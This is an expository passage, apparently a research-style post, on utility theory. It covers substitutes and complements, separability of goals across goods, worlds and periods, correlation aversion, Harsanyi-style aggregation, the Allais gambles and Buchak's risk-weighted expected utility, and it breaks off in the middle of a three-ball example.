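Hicks and Allen avoided the need for a utility scale by replacing marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that would just compensate the agent for losing a little of another. Even "constant marginal utility" can be expressed in these terms. Suppose a shopper's utility from x apples and y pears is 4√x + y, and each fruit costs $1. Whether she has $10 or $100, she buys four apples and spends the rest on pears, because a fifth apple would add less utility than another pear. In general, if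 one good has constant marginal utility, then at given prices all extra income goes to that good, and anyone can observe this without measuring utility.

Hicks and Allen made substitution the normal case. They hold that two goods are always substitutes to some degree when there are no others, and that complementarity makes sense only with at least three. Suppose the cook also buys chocolate, which she would readily trade for salads. If apples then get cheaper, and she loses just enough income to be no better off than before, she will make more salads and eat less chocolate. She will therefore buy more pears as well as more apples. Apples and pears are complementary in the new sense because she replaces chocolate with both of them together. If she instead bought more apples and less of both pears and chocolate, apples and pears would be competing goods.

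Hayek (1942–43), in *The Geometrical Representation of Complementarity*, observed that the new definition concerns movements on a single indifference surface, the three-good version of an indifference curve. One can draw such a surface with contour lines, like a hill on a map, without having to say how much better the next surface up is.

Baumol (1972), in *John R. Hicks' Contribution to Economics*, notes that Hicks and Allen did not know of earlier work along similar lines, including an important article by Eugen Slutsky. According to Lenfant (2006), in *Complementarity and Demand Theory*, complementarity was among the most debated concepts of the 1930s. Economists disagreed even about whether x must be a substitute for y if y is a substitute for x. Samuelson returned to complementarity in a 1974 essay for the fortieth anniversary of what he called, in its title, the Hicks–Allen revolution.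 Both the older and newer meanings are still in use, so a remark about "substitutes" can be true in one sense and false in the other.

### Ngo and the commenter

Ngo wrote that a goal decomposes over features when they have fixed marginal utility, rather than being substitutes or complements. If he meant utility substitutes and utility complements, he was right to exclude them, because utility on a given scale can't be a sum over features if the amount of one affects the marginal utility of another. But requiring fixed marginal utility is too strong. If someone's utility from x apples and y pears is √x + √y, their goal decomposes over apples and pears, even though the marginal utility of each falls as its amount grows. The marginal utility of each feature only has to be independent of the amounts of the others.

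If "substitutes" refers to the rate of trade, Ngo's condition of fixed marginal utilities is the most extreme case of substitution, not an alternative to it. When an apple always adds 1 to utility and a pear always adds 2, the agent will always trade two apples for a pear, so the goods are perfect substitutes.

The commenter's counterexample, x + 2y, is a good one, but the accompanying general claim, that perfect substitutes have fixed marginal utility, gets the implication backwards. Goods with fixed marginal utilities are perfect substitutes, but perfect substitutes are only guaranteed to have fixed marginal utilities on some utility scale. If a stallholder's utility is √(x + 2y), for example, each good's marginal utility falls as she gets more of either good. If she chooses only between sure bundles, she makes the same choices as a stallholder whose utility is x + 2y, and the commenter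 could reply that one may as well use the simpler function. That reply fails if she also has to choose between gambles, because the square root then affects her choices.

### Goods in groups

The commenter also mentioned an older literature on goals that decompose only into groups of features. Consumer theorists call a group of goods "weakly separable" if the agent's ranking of bundles within the group never depends on what she has outside it. The flat hunter met a slightly different condition, in which each group had just one member.

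Bergstrom describes a commuter for whom cars and bicycles do not form a separable group. She would rather have a car than a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but presumably the bicycle if she has none. Her preference changes because petrol complements cars but not bicycles. Adding petrol to the group would remove the problem.

If a group of goods is separable, the agent's utility can be written as U(f(goods in the group), all other goods), where f gives each bundle in the group a single score and U increases with that score. We can construct f by fixing everything outside the group at any level and scoring each bundle by the total utility that results. Separability ensures that the ranking of bundles doesn't depend on the level chosen.

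This lets a shopper make her decisions in two stages. Suppose her utility is

2√apples + 2√pears + √(tea × milk),

that everything costs $1 a unit, and that she has $20.

1. She works out how she would spend any given budget for tea and milk. It is best to buy equal amounts, so a budget of $b buys b/2 of each and adds b/2 to her utility.
2. She divides the $20 between apples, pears, and tea and milk together. Every extra dollar for tea and milk adds ½. At the margin, a dollar spent on apples adds 1/√x if she already has x of them, which falls to ½ at four apples. The same goes for pears.
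3. She therefore spends $4 on apples, $4 on pears and $12 on tea and milk, and buys six units of each of those. Her utility is 4 + 4 + 6 = 14.

Her goal is additive over the three groups, but no rescaling makes it additive over the four goods, because the rate at which she would trade apples for tea depends on how much milk she has. Additivity over the groups still makes her goal much simpler. If each good came in ten possible amounts, recording her value for every combination might take 10,000 numbers. A sum over the groups takes 10 + 10 + 100 = 120, and a sum over all four goods would take 40.

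Robert Strotz described preferences with this branching structure in 1957, and in 1959 William Gorman worked out the conditions under which a shopper can set her budgets using a single price index for each group. Without such indexes, the first stage saves less effort than it seems to. The shopper in the example had to know both prices and work out how to split the money before she could tell what a tea-and-milk budget was worth.

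### Does limited attention produce the groups?

The commenter cited *Two-stage Budgeting with Bounded Rationality* (Pretnar, Olivola and Montgomery, 2021) as showing that limited cognitive resources can give rise to this kind of two-stage choice. The paper supports a narrower claim. Its model takes the categories of spending as given and assumes that utility is a sum over them. Each category contributes a term of the form α ln(q + 1), where q is the amount bought and α is the category's weight, and there is a further term for money left over. In the model, limited attention determines how often a consumer reconsiders the budget for each category.

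In the model, a week goes as follows.

1. The consumer has a budget for each category, which is a share of her income. Chance decides which of the budgets she reviews that week.
2. She resets the budgets under review so as to maximise her expected utility, and leaves the others at last week's shares.
3. She then spends. The amount differs from the plan by a random shock, such as an unexpected bill.
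4. She carries the difference between planned and actual spending in each category into the next week as a "mental account", which affects how much she will spend there.

If she reviewed every budget every week and could foresee the shocks, this would be ordinary two-stage budgeting. Otherwise, money does not move freely between categories. Suppose she underspends on groceries by $10 and overspends on petrol by $25. If she then reviews both budgets, she adjusts each to cancel its own error, and the petrol error has no effect on the grocery budget. But if she reviews only the grocery budget, the petrol error raises or lowers it, depending on her preferences.

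Pretnar and colleagues fitted the model to the weekly spending of 2,509 low-income customers of a large North American bank between September 2013 and January 2016. They sorted the spending into groceries, petrol and car costs, food away from home, and everything else. They estimate that the customers changed an average of 2.48 of these four budgets each week, or 1.70 excluding changes of less than 5% of income. The customers changed all four only slightly more than 15% of the time.

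This is weak evidence that attention was the constraint. The researchers had no record of anyone's budgets and inferred them from erratic weekly spending. They also fitted a version in which everyone reviews every budget every week. Its average prediction error was about 15% of a customer's income, compared with 24% for the version with limited attention. They preferred the limited-attention version because it scored better on a measure of how probable the model makes the data, but the two scores differed by less than 0.001%.

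The paper itself cites a different model, from Kőszegi and Matějka's *Choice Simplification* (2020), for the claim that limited attention creates the groups. In their model, it takes effort for the agent to think about all her options. They do not assume that her utility is separable across categories, but she often behaves as if she had a fixed budget for each one. If theatre tickets become more expensive, she may go to the cinema instead, but she spends about the same on entertainment and buys the same food. The goods she budgets for together tend to be close substitutes, meaning that she would readily trade one for another.

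In this model, the agent's spending looks separable because thinking takes effort, and her preferences need not be separable. Someone who observed only her purchases could easily conclude that her goal decomposes into food, entertainment and so on, when in fact the value she places on each depends on the others and she plans them separately to save effort.

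## Two prizes and one coin, where risk aversion and substitution meet

Choices between sure bundles can't show whether two goods are utility substitutes, but choices between gambles can, at least for an agent who maximises expected utility. Suppose two prizes depend on one toss of a fair coin. Gamble A gives the agent both prizes on heads and neither on tails. Gamble B gives her the first prize on heads and the second on tails. Both gambles give her a 50% chance of winning each prize, so the gambles differ only in whether the prizes come together.

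| Utility of n prizes | Gamble A | Gamble B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | ½ × √2 + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.71 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | B |
| n | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | Indifferent |
| n² | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | A |

All three utility functions rank two prizes above one and one above none, but each leads to a different attitude to the gambles. Economists call a preference for B "correlation aversion".

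Write u(1, 0) for the utility of having only the first prize, u(1, 1) for having both, and so on. The agent prefers B exactly when

½u(1, 0) + ½u(0, 1) > ½u(1, 1) + ½u(0, 0).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

u(1, 0) − u(0, 0) > u(1, 1) − u(0, 1).

The left side is what the first prize adds when she has nothing, and the right side is what it adds when she already has the second. So she prefers B exactly when the prizes are utility substitutes, meaning that each adds less when she has the other. If the prizes were a left shoe and a right shoe, each would add more when she had the other, and she would prefer A.

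Every total in the table is a sum of one term for heads and one for tails. But √n is not a sum of one term for each prize, because a prize adds 1 if it is the only one and 0.41 if it is the second. The same is true whenever utility is a strictly concave function of a total such as x + y, because having more of one part reduces what the other adds. An expected-utility agent who is risk-averse about a total therefore has a goal that is additive over worlds but not over the parts of a world. In this sense, Ngo was right that risk aversion can stop a goal from decomposing. For example, an agent with utility √(total copper) can score each possible world separately, but not each region of space within a world.

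There seem to be two different reasons for preferring B. One person might have little use for a second prize. Another might enjoy the second prize as much as the first prize but dread going home with nothing. Expected utility theory represents both reasons with a single utility function, so these two people could have the same utilities. On the constructivist picture of utility, this is the right result. On the realistic picture, the second person's degrees of desire are additive over the prizes, and her choice of B shows that she doesn't maximise the expected value of those degrees of desire.

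### Risk aversion about one good at a time

An agent can dislike risk in each good without caring how the goods are paired, and the reverse is also possible. In the table, a fair coin decides the outcome of each gamble. The first gamble gives either four apples and four pears or one of each. The second gives either four apples and one pear or one apple and four pears.

| Utility | Risk in apples, with pears fixed | (4, 4) or (1, 1) | (4, 1) or (1, 4) |
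|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | Averse | 3 | 3 |
| √(xy) | Averse | 2.5 | 2 |
| x + y − xy/10 | Neutral | 4.15 | 4.6 |

An agent with the last function, which makes sense for fewer than ten of each fruit, is correlation-averse but does not object to a fair gamble on apples alone.

*Some consequences of correlation aversion in decision science* (2010) models correlation aversion in general with a step that Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny defined in 1980. The step moves some probability from mixed results, such as many apples with few pears, to results in which both amounts are high or both are low. The chances for each good on its own stay the same. Replacing gamble B with gamble A is one such step, and a correlation-averse agent dislikes all of them. Such an agent likes to hedge, like an investor who combines shares that tend to move in opposite directions.

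If an agent is indifferent to all such steps, her preferences have additive independence. They depend on the chances of each amount of each good, but not on how the amounts are paired. Peter Fishburn studied conditions of this kind in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) made them familiar to decision analysts. For an agent who maximises expected utility, additive independence holds exactly when utility is a sum over the goods. To see why, choose a reference bundle (x₀, y₀) and give it a utility of zero. Equal chances of (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) involve the same amounts, with the same probabilities, as equal chances of (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). If the agent is indifferent between these gambles, then

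u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).

Additive independence is a stronger condition than additivity for sure bundles. An agent with utility xy ranks bundles of positive amounts as if she were adding logarithms, but she doesn't choose between gambles that way. If she did, she would be indifferent between the two gambles in the table, but she values them at 8.5 and 4.

The argument also assumes expected utility. Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, describes an agent who works out the expected value of √x and the expected value of √y, then multiplies them. How the goods are paired makes no difference to her, even though they are complements in her utility for sure bundles, which is √(xy). As long as the amount of one good is fixed, she satisfies the independence axiom for gambles on the other. But she violates it for gambles on both:

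1. Equal chances of (1, 1) and (4, ¼) are worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 to her.
2. Equal chances of (1, 2.56) and (2.25, 0.04) are worth 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125, so the two gambles are equally good.
3. If she has only a 50% chance of playing either gamble, and otherwise gets (¼, ¼), the values become 0.625 and 0.6125. By independence, they should still be equal.

Her goal is therefore not a sum over worlds. It does not satisfy the condition Selden calls coherence. Under that condition, if we replace each outcome of a gamble with another that would be just as good if received for certain, the new gamble is as good as the original.

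### Measuring how two goods interact

Additive independence is a strong condition, so decision analysts looked for a weaker one that would still make utility functions manageable. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, started from John Pratt's measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, which is how sharply utility bends relative to its slope. One good is risk independent of another if the measure for the first doesn't depend on the amount of the second.

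The stallholder with utility √(x + 2y) fails this test. If she has no pears, a coin flip for sixteen apples or none is as good to her as four apples. If she has eight pears, the same flip is as good to her as 7.31 apples, because the money from the pears makes her less cautious. But a stallholder with utility 1 − e^(−(x + 2y)) passes, since her caution about apples doesn't depend on how many pears she has.

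Keeney proved that if each good is risk independent of the other, a single number k describes the whole interaction. Set the utility of the reference bundle to zero, and let u₁(x) be the utility of x apples with the reference amount of pears, and u₂(y) the reverse. Then

u(x, y) = u₁(x) + u₂(y) + k × u₁(x) × u₂(y).

The proof is short. If her attitude to gambles on apples never depends on pears, then changing the number of pears can only stretch or shift her utility curve for apples, so u(x, y) = f(y)u₁(x) + u₂(y). By the same reasoning about pears, u(x, y) = g(x)u₂(y) + u₁(x). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

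(f(y) − 1)/u₂(y) = (g(x) − 1)/u₁(x).

The left side depends only on pears and the right side only on apples, so both must equal a constant, which is k.

If each prize is worth 1 on its own, both together are worth 2 + k. So k is about −0.59 for the agent with utility √n, 0 for the one with utility n, and 2 for the one with utility n². The prizes are utility substitutes if k is negative and complements if it is positive, and the goal is additive over them only if k is zero.

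The weaker condition leaves an analyst with a lot to find out when there are many features. Keeney generalised it to utility independence, which also applies to features that are not amounts. He showed that if every feature is utility independent, the analyst needs a utility curve for each feature and the utility of every combination in which each feature is at either a high or a low level. With ten features, that is 1,024 combinations, as many as for Schwarz's agent with ten yes-or-no questions.

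Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, called correlation aversion by an earlier name, multivariate risk aversion, and described it as a kind of risk aversion that exists only when there is more than one attribute. He compared three separable forms of utility, including the additive form, and only the one he called negative multiplicative has this property. The stallholder with exponential utility, whose k is −1, illustrates the name "negative multiplicative", because her utility, 1 − e^(−x) × e^(−2y), is a constant minus a product.

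### Separability in two directions at once

The gambles on apples and pears fit into a table with four cells.

| | Apples | Pears |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | a | b |
| Tails | c | d |

The row for a world is separable if the agent's ranking of what she might get in that world never depends on what she gets in the other. The column for a prize is separable if her ranking of the ways to spread that prize over the worlds never depends on how the other prize is spread. Correlation aversion makes columns inseparable. For example, the agent with utility √n wants the first prize on heads if the second comes on tails, but on tails if the second comes on heads.

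Suppose instead that every row and every column is separable. Suppose also that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that she always wants more in each cell. With at least two rows and two columns, her goal must then be a sum of one term for each cell:

V(a, b, c, d) = V₁(a) + V₂(b) + V₃(c) + V₄(d).

André Nataf proved a result of this kind in 1948, in a study of how to add up the output of many producers. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, proved a more general version in which some combinations may be impossible. The possible combinations must leave room to vary each amount slightly, and they must form a connected set. The set must stay connected if one fixes the amount in any cell or considers only equally good options.

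The proof relies on a theorem that William Gorman published in 1968. If two separable groups of cells overlap, and every cell matters, then the cells they share are also a separable group, and so are the two groups combined. The steps for the four-cell table are as follows.

1. The heads row and the apples column share cell a. By Gorman's theorem, a is separable on its own, and so is the group a, b, c. Every other cell and every other group of three is separable for the same reason.
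2. The groups a, b, c and b, c, d share b and c, so this diagonal pair is separable. So is the pair a and d.
3. Every group of cells is now separable, which is strong separability. There are four cells, and Debreu's theorem requires at least three, so the preferences have an additive representation.

The two conditions are each weak, but together they rule out every interaction between the cells. Someone might accept that her ranking of outcomes in one world shouldn't depend on the outcome in another, and that her ranking of gambles on apples shouldn't depend on pears, without noticing this consequence.

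The theorem allows curves of any shape, as long as they are continuous and increasing. An agent with utility √x + √y in each world has separable rows and columns, and she will turn down a fair gamble on apples or on pears. But she is indifferent between gambles A and B, because their totals have the same terms.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If the columns are people rather than goods, the theorem is about how a society should weigh its members' interests. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that it should add up their utilities. He assumed that each person maximises expected utility, as does an impartial planner, and that the planner follows the Pareto principle. This means she is indifferent between two policies if everyone else is, and prefers a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody. He proved that her utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

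Mongin and Pivato reach the same conclusion from weaker assumptions, without requiring that anyone maximise expected utility. They assume that a policy is better overall if its results are better in some world and equally good in the rest, and that the planner ranks social outcomes the same way in every world. Together with the Pareto principle and the technical conditions, these assumptions make both rows and columns separable. It follows that the planner and all the individuals maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and that the planner's goal is a sum over both people and worlds.

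This is a stronger argument for adding up utilities than Harsanyi's, but its premises are harder to accept. People often disagree about probabilities, and there is little reason to expect agreement if probabilities are purely personal starting points, though it is no problem if they are objective features of the world. Mongin and Pivato find it unclear whether the requirement is merely severe or makes the planner's task impossible. They also show that replacing the sure-thing principle with one of its recent generalisations doesn't help, because the other conditions still imply expected utility.

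Harsanyi's planner can still be averse to risk in a person's income if that person's utility is concave. But she is indifferent between gamble A and gamble B if the two prizes go to different people. Whether fairness should make her prefer one is a separate dispute.

### Are the conditions too strong?

The theorem also implies that if an additive goal is implausible in some case, at least one of the theorem's conditions must be wrong there. Mongin and Pivato suggest that many economists will reason this way about consumer goods, since separability over goods leaves no room to classify them as substitutes and complements. Mongin and Pivato are more sympathetic to an additive goal for consumption over time, but they mention habits, because what someone consumes today can change how much she enjoys the same thing tomorrow.

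Nisan's blog post *A fungibility theorem* prompted a long argument about a related result. Nisan imagines someone with several values, such as her own welfare, her family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, each measured by a number. She chooses a policy for the rest of her life. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other gives her more of one value, on average, without giving her less of another. The theorem is that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the expected values, for some set of non-negative weights.

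She can choose between two policies at random, so the combinations of expected values she can reach form a set without dents. At any point on the set's outer edge, a plane can touch the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that plane gives the weights.

A commenter objected with food and water. Suppose someone with f units of food and w units of water, up to 1,000 of each, survives for

0.001f + 0.001w + min(f, w)

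days. She can have 100 units of each, or 1,000 units of one of them, chosen at random. The random option gives her an average of 500 units of each, so it is better on both counts. But it lets her live for only one day, while 100 units of each would last her 100.2 days. If food and water are the values on her list, she should not want a Pareto-optimal policy.

Another participant suggested replacing a value with its logarithm if the person is risk-averse about it. That works for risk aversion about each value on its own, but it doesn't solve the problem here, which is that food is worth little without water. Nisan replied that the example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A person with three units of water and no food would prefer three units of food to a 50% chance of seven, so she isn't trying to maximise her expected amount of food.

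The commenter then changed the example so that she survives for f × w days. With any fixed amount of water, she now wants to maximise expected food. Nisan answered that the theorem requires more. She must want to maximise expected food whenever her options give her the same *expected* amount of water, even if they pair food and water differently. The example fails this condition. Equal chances of ten units of both or nothing give her an average of 50 days, while equal chances of ten units of food alone or of water alone give her none. These are gambles A and B again, and the condition requires her to be indifferent between them because their expected amounts of food and water are the same.

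The commenter accepted this and asked whether what people ordinarily regard as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's average happiness, meet the condition. The reply was, "Admittedly, I'm pretty sure they don't." So the theorem can't show that someone's values are additive, because one has to know that the values don't interact before applying it. Another participant proposed replacing food and water on the list with survival. This resembles adding petrol to the commuter's group of cars and bicycles, and it helps only if survival doesn't interact with the remaining values.

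### Risk and time

The columns can also be periods of time. Economists often assume that people maximise discounted expected utility, which for a plan that gives an amount c of consumption in each period and each world is

Σ (probability of the world) × Σ (discount factor of the period) × U(c).

The inner sum runs over periods and the outer sum over worlds. The curvature of U determines both how much someone dislikes a gamble on this year's consumption and how reluctant she is to have a lean year followed by a rich one.

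If U is √c, her relative risk aversion, −cU″/U′, is ½, and her elasticity of substitution between periods is 2. If U is −1/c, these numbers are 2 and ½. The two numbers multiply to 1 for all utility functions of this family, so a person who is more cautious about risk must also be less willing to shift consumption between periods. Yet it doesn't seem odd for someone to hate gambling but happily save for years for a long holiday.

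Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman found a general way to separate risk aversion from substitution. As Selden notes, they pointed out in 1974 that if an agent maximises expected utility, her utility function for gambles is a rescaling of the one that ranks sure bundles. A more concave rescaling therefore makes her more cautious without changing how she ranks sure plans. Suppose she scores a plan that gives her x this year and y next year at (√x + √y)², and maximises the expected logarithm of the score. She trades off sure amounts just as someone with utility √x + √y would. If she gets 4 this year, and a coin decides whether she gets 16 or 1 next year, the plan scores either 36 or 9. She values this gamble the same as a sure score of 18, whereas someone who maximised the expected value of √x + √y would value it the same as a sure score of 20.25.

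Her goal is still additive over worlds, but no longer over years, and her past now affects her attitude to later risks. If she gets 4 this year, next year's flip between 16 and 1 is as good as a sure 5.03. If she gets nothing this year, the same flip is as good as a sure 4.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin (1989), building on work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus, separated the two attitudes by working through time recursively. Their agent first replaces next year's gamble with the sure amount she values equally, then combines that amount with what she has this year. Under the same formulas as before, if the coin toss happens next year, the flip between 16 and 1 is worth 4 to her, and the plan scores (√4 + √4)² = 16. If the toss happens today, she learns at once whether her plan scores 36 or 9, and she values that gamble at 18. She would therefore give something up to learn the result early,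 even if she couldn't use the information. Many economists count this against the model. The Kihlstrom–Mirman agent has no such preference, because she scores whole plans before she considers the risk.

Discounted expected utility also predicts that people will seek risk about when they receive a prize, contrary to the experimental evidence. Ke and Zhang (2026) report this finding, by Patrick DeJarnette and others, in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*. Suppose each year's delay halves the value of a prize. A prize in two years is then worth a quarter of its present value, while an even chance of getting it in one year or three is worth ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅛, or about 31%. To fix this, DeJarnette and his colleagues proposed applying a concave function after discounting, as Kihlstrom and Mirman do. With a logarithm, the agent is indifferent between the two options, and with a more concave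 function she prefers the certain date.

### No middle ground

*The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) derives discounted expected utility, which looks like a collection of strong assumptions, from five conditions that few people would object to. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and they are continuous. More money in any period and world is better. Replacing the gamble in one period with a better gamble improves the whole plan, and so does replacing the sequence of payments in one world with a better sequence. The last two conditions make columns and rows separable and ensure the same ranking of gambles in every period and of sequences in every world, so all the terms in the sum share one utility function.

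The theory therefore can't be weakened only slightly. Many economists want to allow some interaction between worlds while keeping the modest requirement that improving the result in one world improves the whole. That is possible with a single set of components, but Li and colleagues show that with two, such as worlds and periods, an agent whose rows and columns are all separable can't have any interactions at all.

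"Additive Goals over Possible Worlds" gives the example of a manager who adds up the payments in each world and then gives extra weight to the world with the lower total. Say this weight is 60%. She will receive 2 next year if a coin lands on tails, and can choose whether to receive 1 this year on heads or on tails. Choosing heads gives her a total of 1 on heads and 2 on tails, worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Choosing tails gives her 0 on heads and 3 on tails, worth 1.2, so she chooses heads. But if next year's payment comes on heads, she chooses tails. Her choice this year therefore depends on next year's payment, although she wanted to treat the years separately as well as be pessimistic about risk.

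She could keep the years separate by applying her pessimism to each year's gamble first and then adding the results. But then her ranking of payments on heads would depend on what tails pays. She would rather receive 1 on heads in the same year that tails pays 1, since this makes that year's payment certain. An agent whose goal is not a sum over all the cells must give up separability either for worlds or for periods.

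Li and colleagues think that, other things being equal, the agent should keep separability across worlds because outcomes in different worlds are mutually exclusive, the reason that persuaded Samuelson. They consider separability less plausible between people and least plausible between periods of one person's life. Someone who cares about the spread of possible results could object here as before. The ranking is also informal, as they acknowledge, and other considerations can override it. Their impossibility result is more secure, although it assumes that the agent can compare every possible table of payments. If each plan contained only one nonzero payment, for example, some theories could avoid the impossibility.

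Ke and Zhang offer a framework that includes both orders of calculation and the recursive method. An agent can combine the features of each outcome and then take the expected value, which is why the agent with utility √n prefers gamble B. Or she can first take the expected amount of each feature. Gambles A and B both give her half of each prize on average, so she is then indifferent between them. In their framework, the agent arranges features in a tree. She considers the risks to features at the same point together, those on different branches separately, and those further down a branch given what has happened above.

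This describes a wide range of behaviour, including that of people who consider each source of income separately. Such people can lose money. Suppose someone has two investments, one that pays $100 on heads and another that pays $100 on tails, so together they always pay $100. If she values each one separately with the utility function √x, each is worth $25 to her, so she would exchange both for a sure $60. If she considered them together, she would turn down the $60. Ke and Zhang show that grouping more sources of income together makes it easier to avoid choosing an option that is certainly worse.

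## The Allais gambles and risk aversion that does not add up

The gambles that Allais presented in Paris test whether a person's caution adds up over possible worlds. In Buchak's version, someone makes two separate choices, one between L1 and L2 and the other between L3 and L4:

- L1: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing
- L2: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- L3: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
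- L4: $1 million for certain

Buchak imagines Maurice, who prefers L1 to L2 because he could get nothing from either, his chances of winning are almost equal, and L1 pays far more. He also prefers L4 to L3 because L4 guarantees $1 million, and for him L3's chance of $5 million doesn't make up for the possibility of getting nothing.

Each choice seems reasonable, but no utilities u₀, u₁ and u₅ for $0, $1 million and $5 million make both choices maximise expected utility.

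1. If Maurice prefers L1 to L2, then 0.1u₅ + 0.9u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀. Subtracting 0.89u₀ from both sides leaves 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.
2. If he prefers L4 to L3, then u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀. Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides leaves 0.11u₁ > 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀.
3. These two results contradict each other.

The proof assumes nothing about how utility rises with money, so a more sharply curved utility function does not help. If u₀ is 0 and u₁ is 1, an expected-utility agent takes L1 and L3 when u₅ is above 1.1, and L2 and L4 when it is below.

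Ahmed's *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, sets out the gambles as a table of worlds. Suppose Maurice draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| L2 | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| L4 | $1m | $1m | $1m |

L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and L3 and L4 also pay the same as each other on those tickets. On the other tickets, L3 matches L1 and L4 matches L2. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should prefer L3 to L4. If money is all that matters to Maurice, his goal is not a sum of scores over these worlds, even if each world has its own scoring function.

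Allais offered the gambles as an argument about what it is rational to prefer. Decision theorists only began in the late 1970s to treat them mainly as evidence that expected utility theory does not accurately describe people's choices.

### Two reasons to play safe

Buchak thinks expected utility fails here because it treats two different reasons for caution as one. Alice prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 because, once she has her bus fare, more money would do little for her. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Buchak calls Alice's reason local, because it concerns the value of particular outcomes, and Bob's global, because it concerns the gamble as a whole, including its worst outcome and how widely its outcomes are spread.

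A few choices may not be enough to tell such people apart. Suppose Bob's utility is simply the number of dollars he gets, but he values a chance p of a prize at p² times the prize. The flip for $100 is then worth $25 to him, the same as it is worth to the agent whose utility is √x. These two agree about every gamble between a prize and nothing, since both value a chance p of $x at p²x dollars, though Bob does so because of how he treats chances and the other agent because of how she values money.

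The two value the flip differently when the worst outcome is better than nothing. If the coin pays $200 or $100, Bob adds a quarter of the possible $100 gain to the guaranteed $100, so the flip is worth $125 to him, compared with about $145.71 to her. His goal, unlike hers, is linear in money. But it is not linear in probability, and cases with more outcomes will show that it is not additive over worlds either.

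### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), allows for both kinds of caution. It adds a risk function, r, to the usual probabilities and utilities. To value a gamble:

1. Order its outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and write p₁ to pₙ for their probabilities.
2. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is certain to do at least that well.
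3. For each step up to a better outcome, add the gain in utility times r(the probability of getting at least that much).

This gives

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The risk function must have r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. One of Buchak's examples is a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The agent is sure of $1 and has a ½ chance of at least $1 more and a ¼ chance of a further $2. If her utility is linear in money and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = $1.375 to her, although it pays $2 on average.

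If r(p) = p, the formula is equivalent to expected utility. With r(p) = p², which bends upwards, an extra percentage point counts for more the likelier the gain already is. Raising a chance from 0% to 1% adds 0.0001 to its weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199. Buchak considers this kind of weighting to be risk aversion proper, whatever the shape of the utility function. In the most extreme case, r(p) is 0 for every p below 1, and the agent considers only the worst outcome.

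Now let r(p) = p² and give nothing, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Gamble | Calculation | REU |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1² × 2 | 0.02 |
| L2 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| L3 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| L4 | 1 | 1 |

This agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as Maurice does, but her preferences depend on her utilities as well as her risk function. They would be the same if the utility of $5 million were anything between 1.21 and 2.99. If it were 5, as it would be if her utility were linear in money, L3 would be worth 1.0201 and she would choose it over L4.

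Some utilities will produce Maurice's choices as long as

r(0.11) − r(0.1) < 1 − r(0.99).

One percentage point must count for more when it turns 99% into certainty than when it turns 10% into 11%. Under expected utility, it counts for 0.01 in both cases. Every strictly convex risk function (one that gets steeper throughout) satisfies the condition, and so do some that are steep only near the ends.

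Bob and the agent with utility √x choose differently if the top prize is $2 million instead of $5 million. The utilities in the table are then Bob's, in millions of dollars, so he chooses L1 and L4. The agent with utility √x also chooses L1, but she prefers L3 to L4, since 0.89 × √1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 1.03.

Buchak holds that any agent who pursues aims under uncertainty has to decide how much weight to give a guarantee compared with the possibility of something better, and that beliefs and desires leave this open. The risk function represents that decision. It doesn't represent pessimism, which would mean that Bob thinks good outcomes less likely than they are. An REU agent has fixed probabilities, and if she thinks one event is more likely than another, she always prefers to have the better prize depend on the more likely one. The risk function also doesn't measure a desire for safety on top of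 the desire for money. A defender of expected utility replies that beliefs and desires don't leave the decision open, because r(p) = p is the only rational policy.

### Three balls and a shared outcome

Suppose again that the agent draws a red, white or blue ball, each with probability 1/3. With r(p) = p², she chooses between a risky gamble, whose utilities on red, white and blue are (10, 0, z), and a safe one, whose utilities are (3, 3, z).

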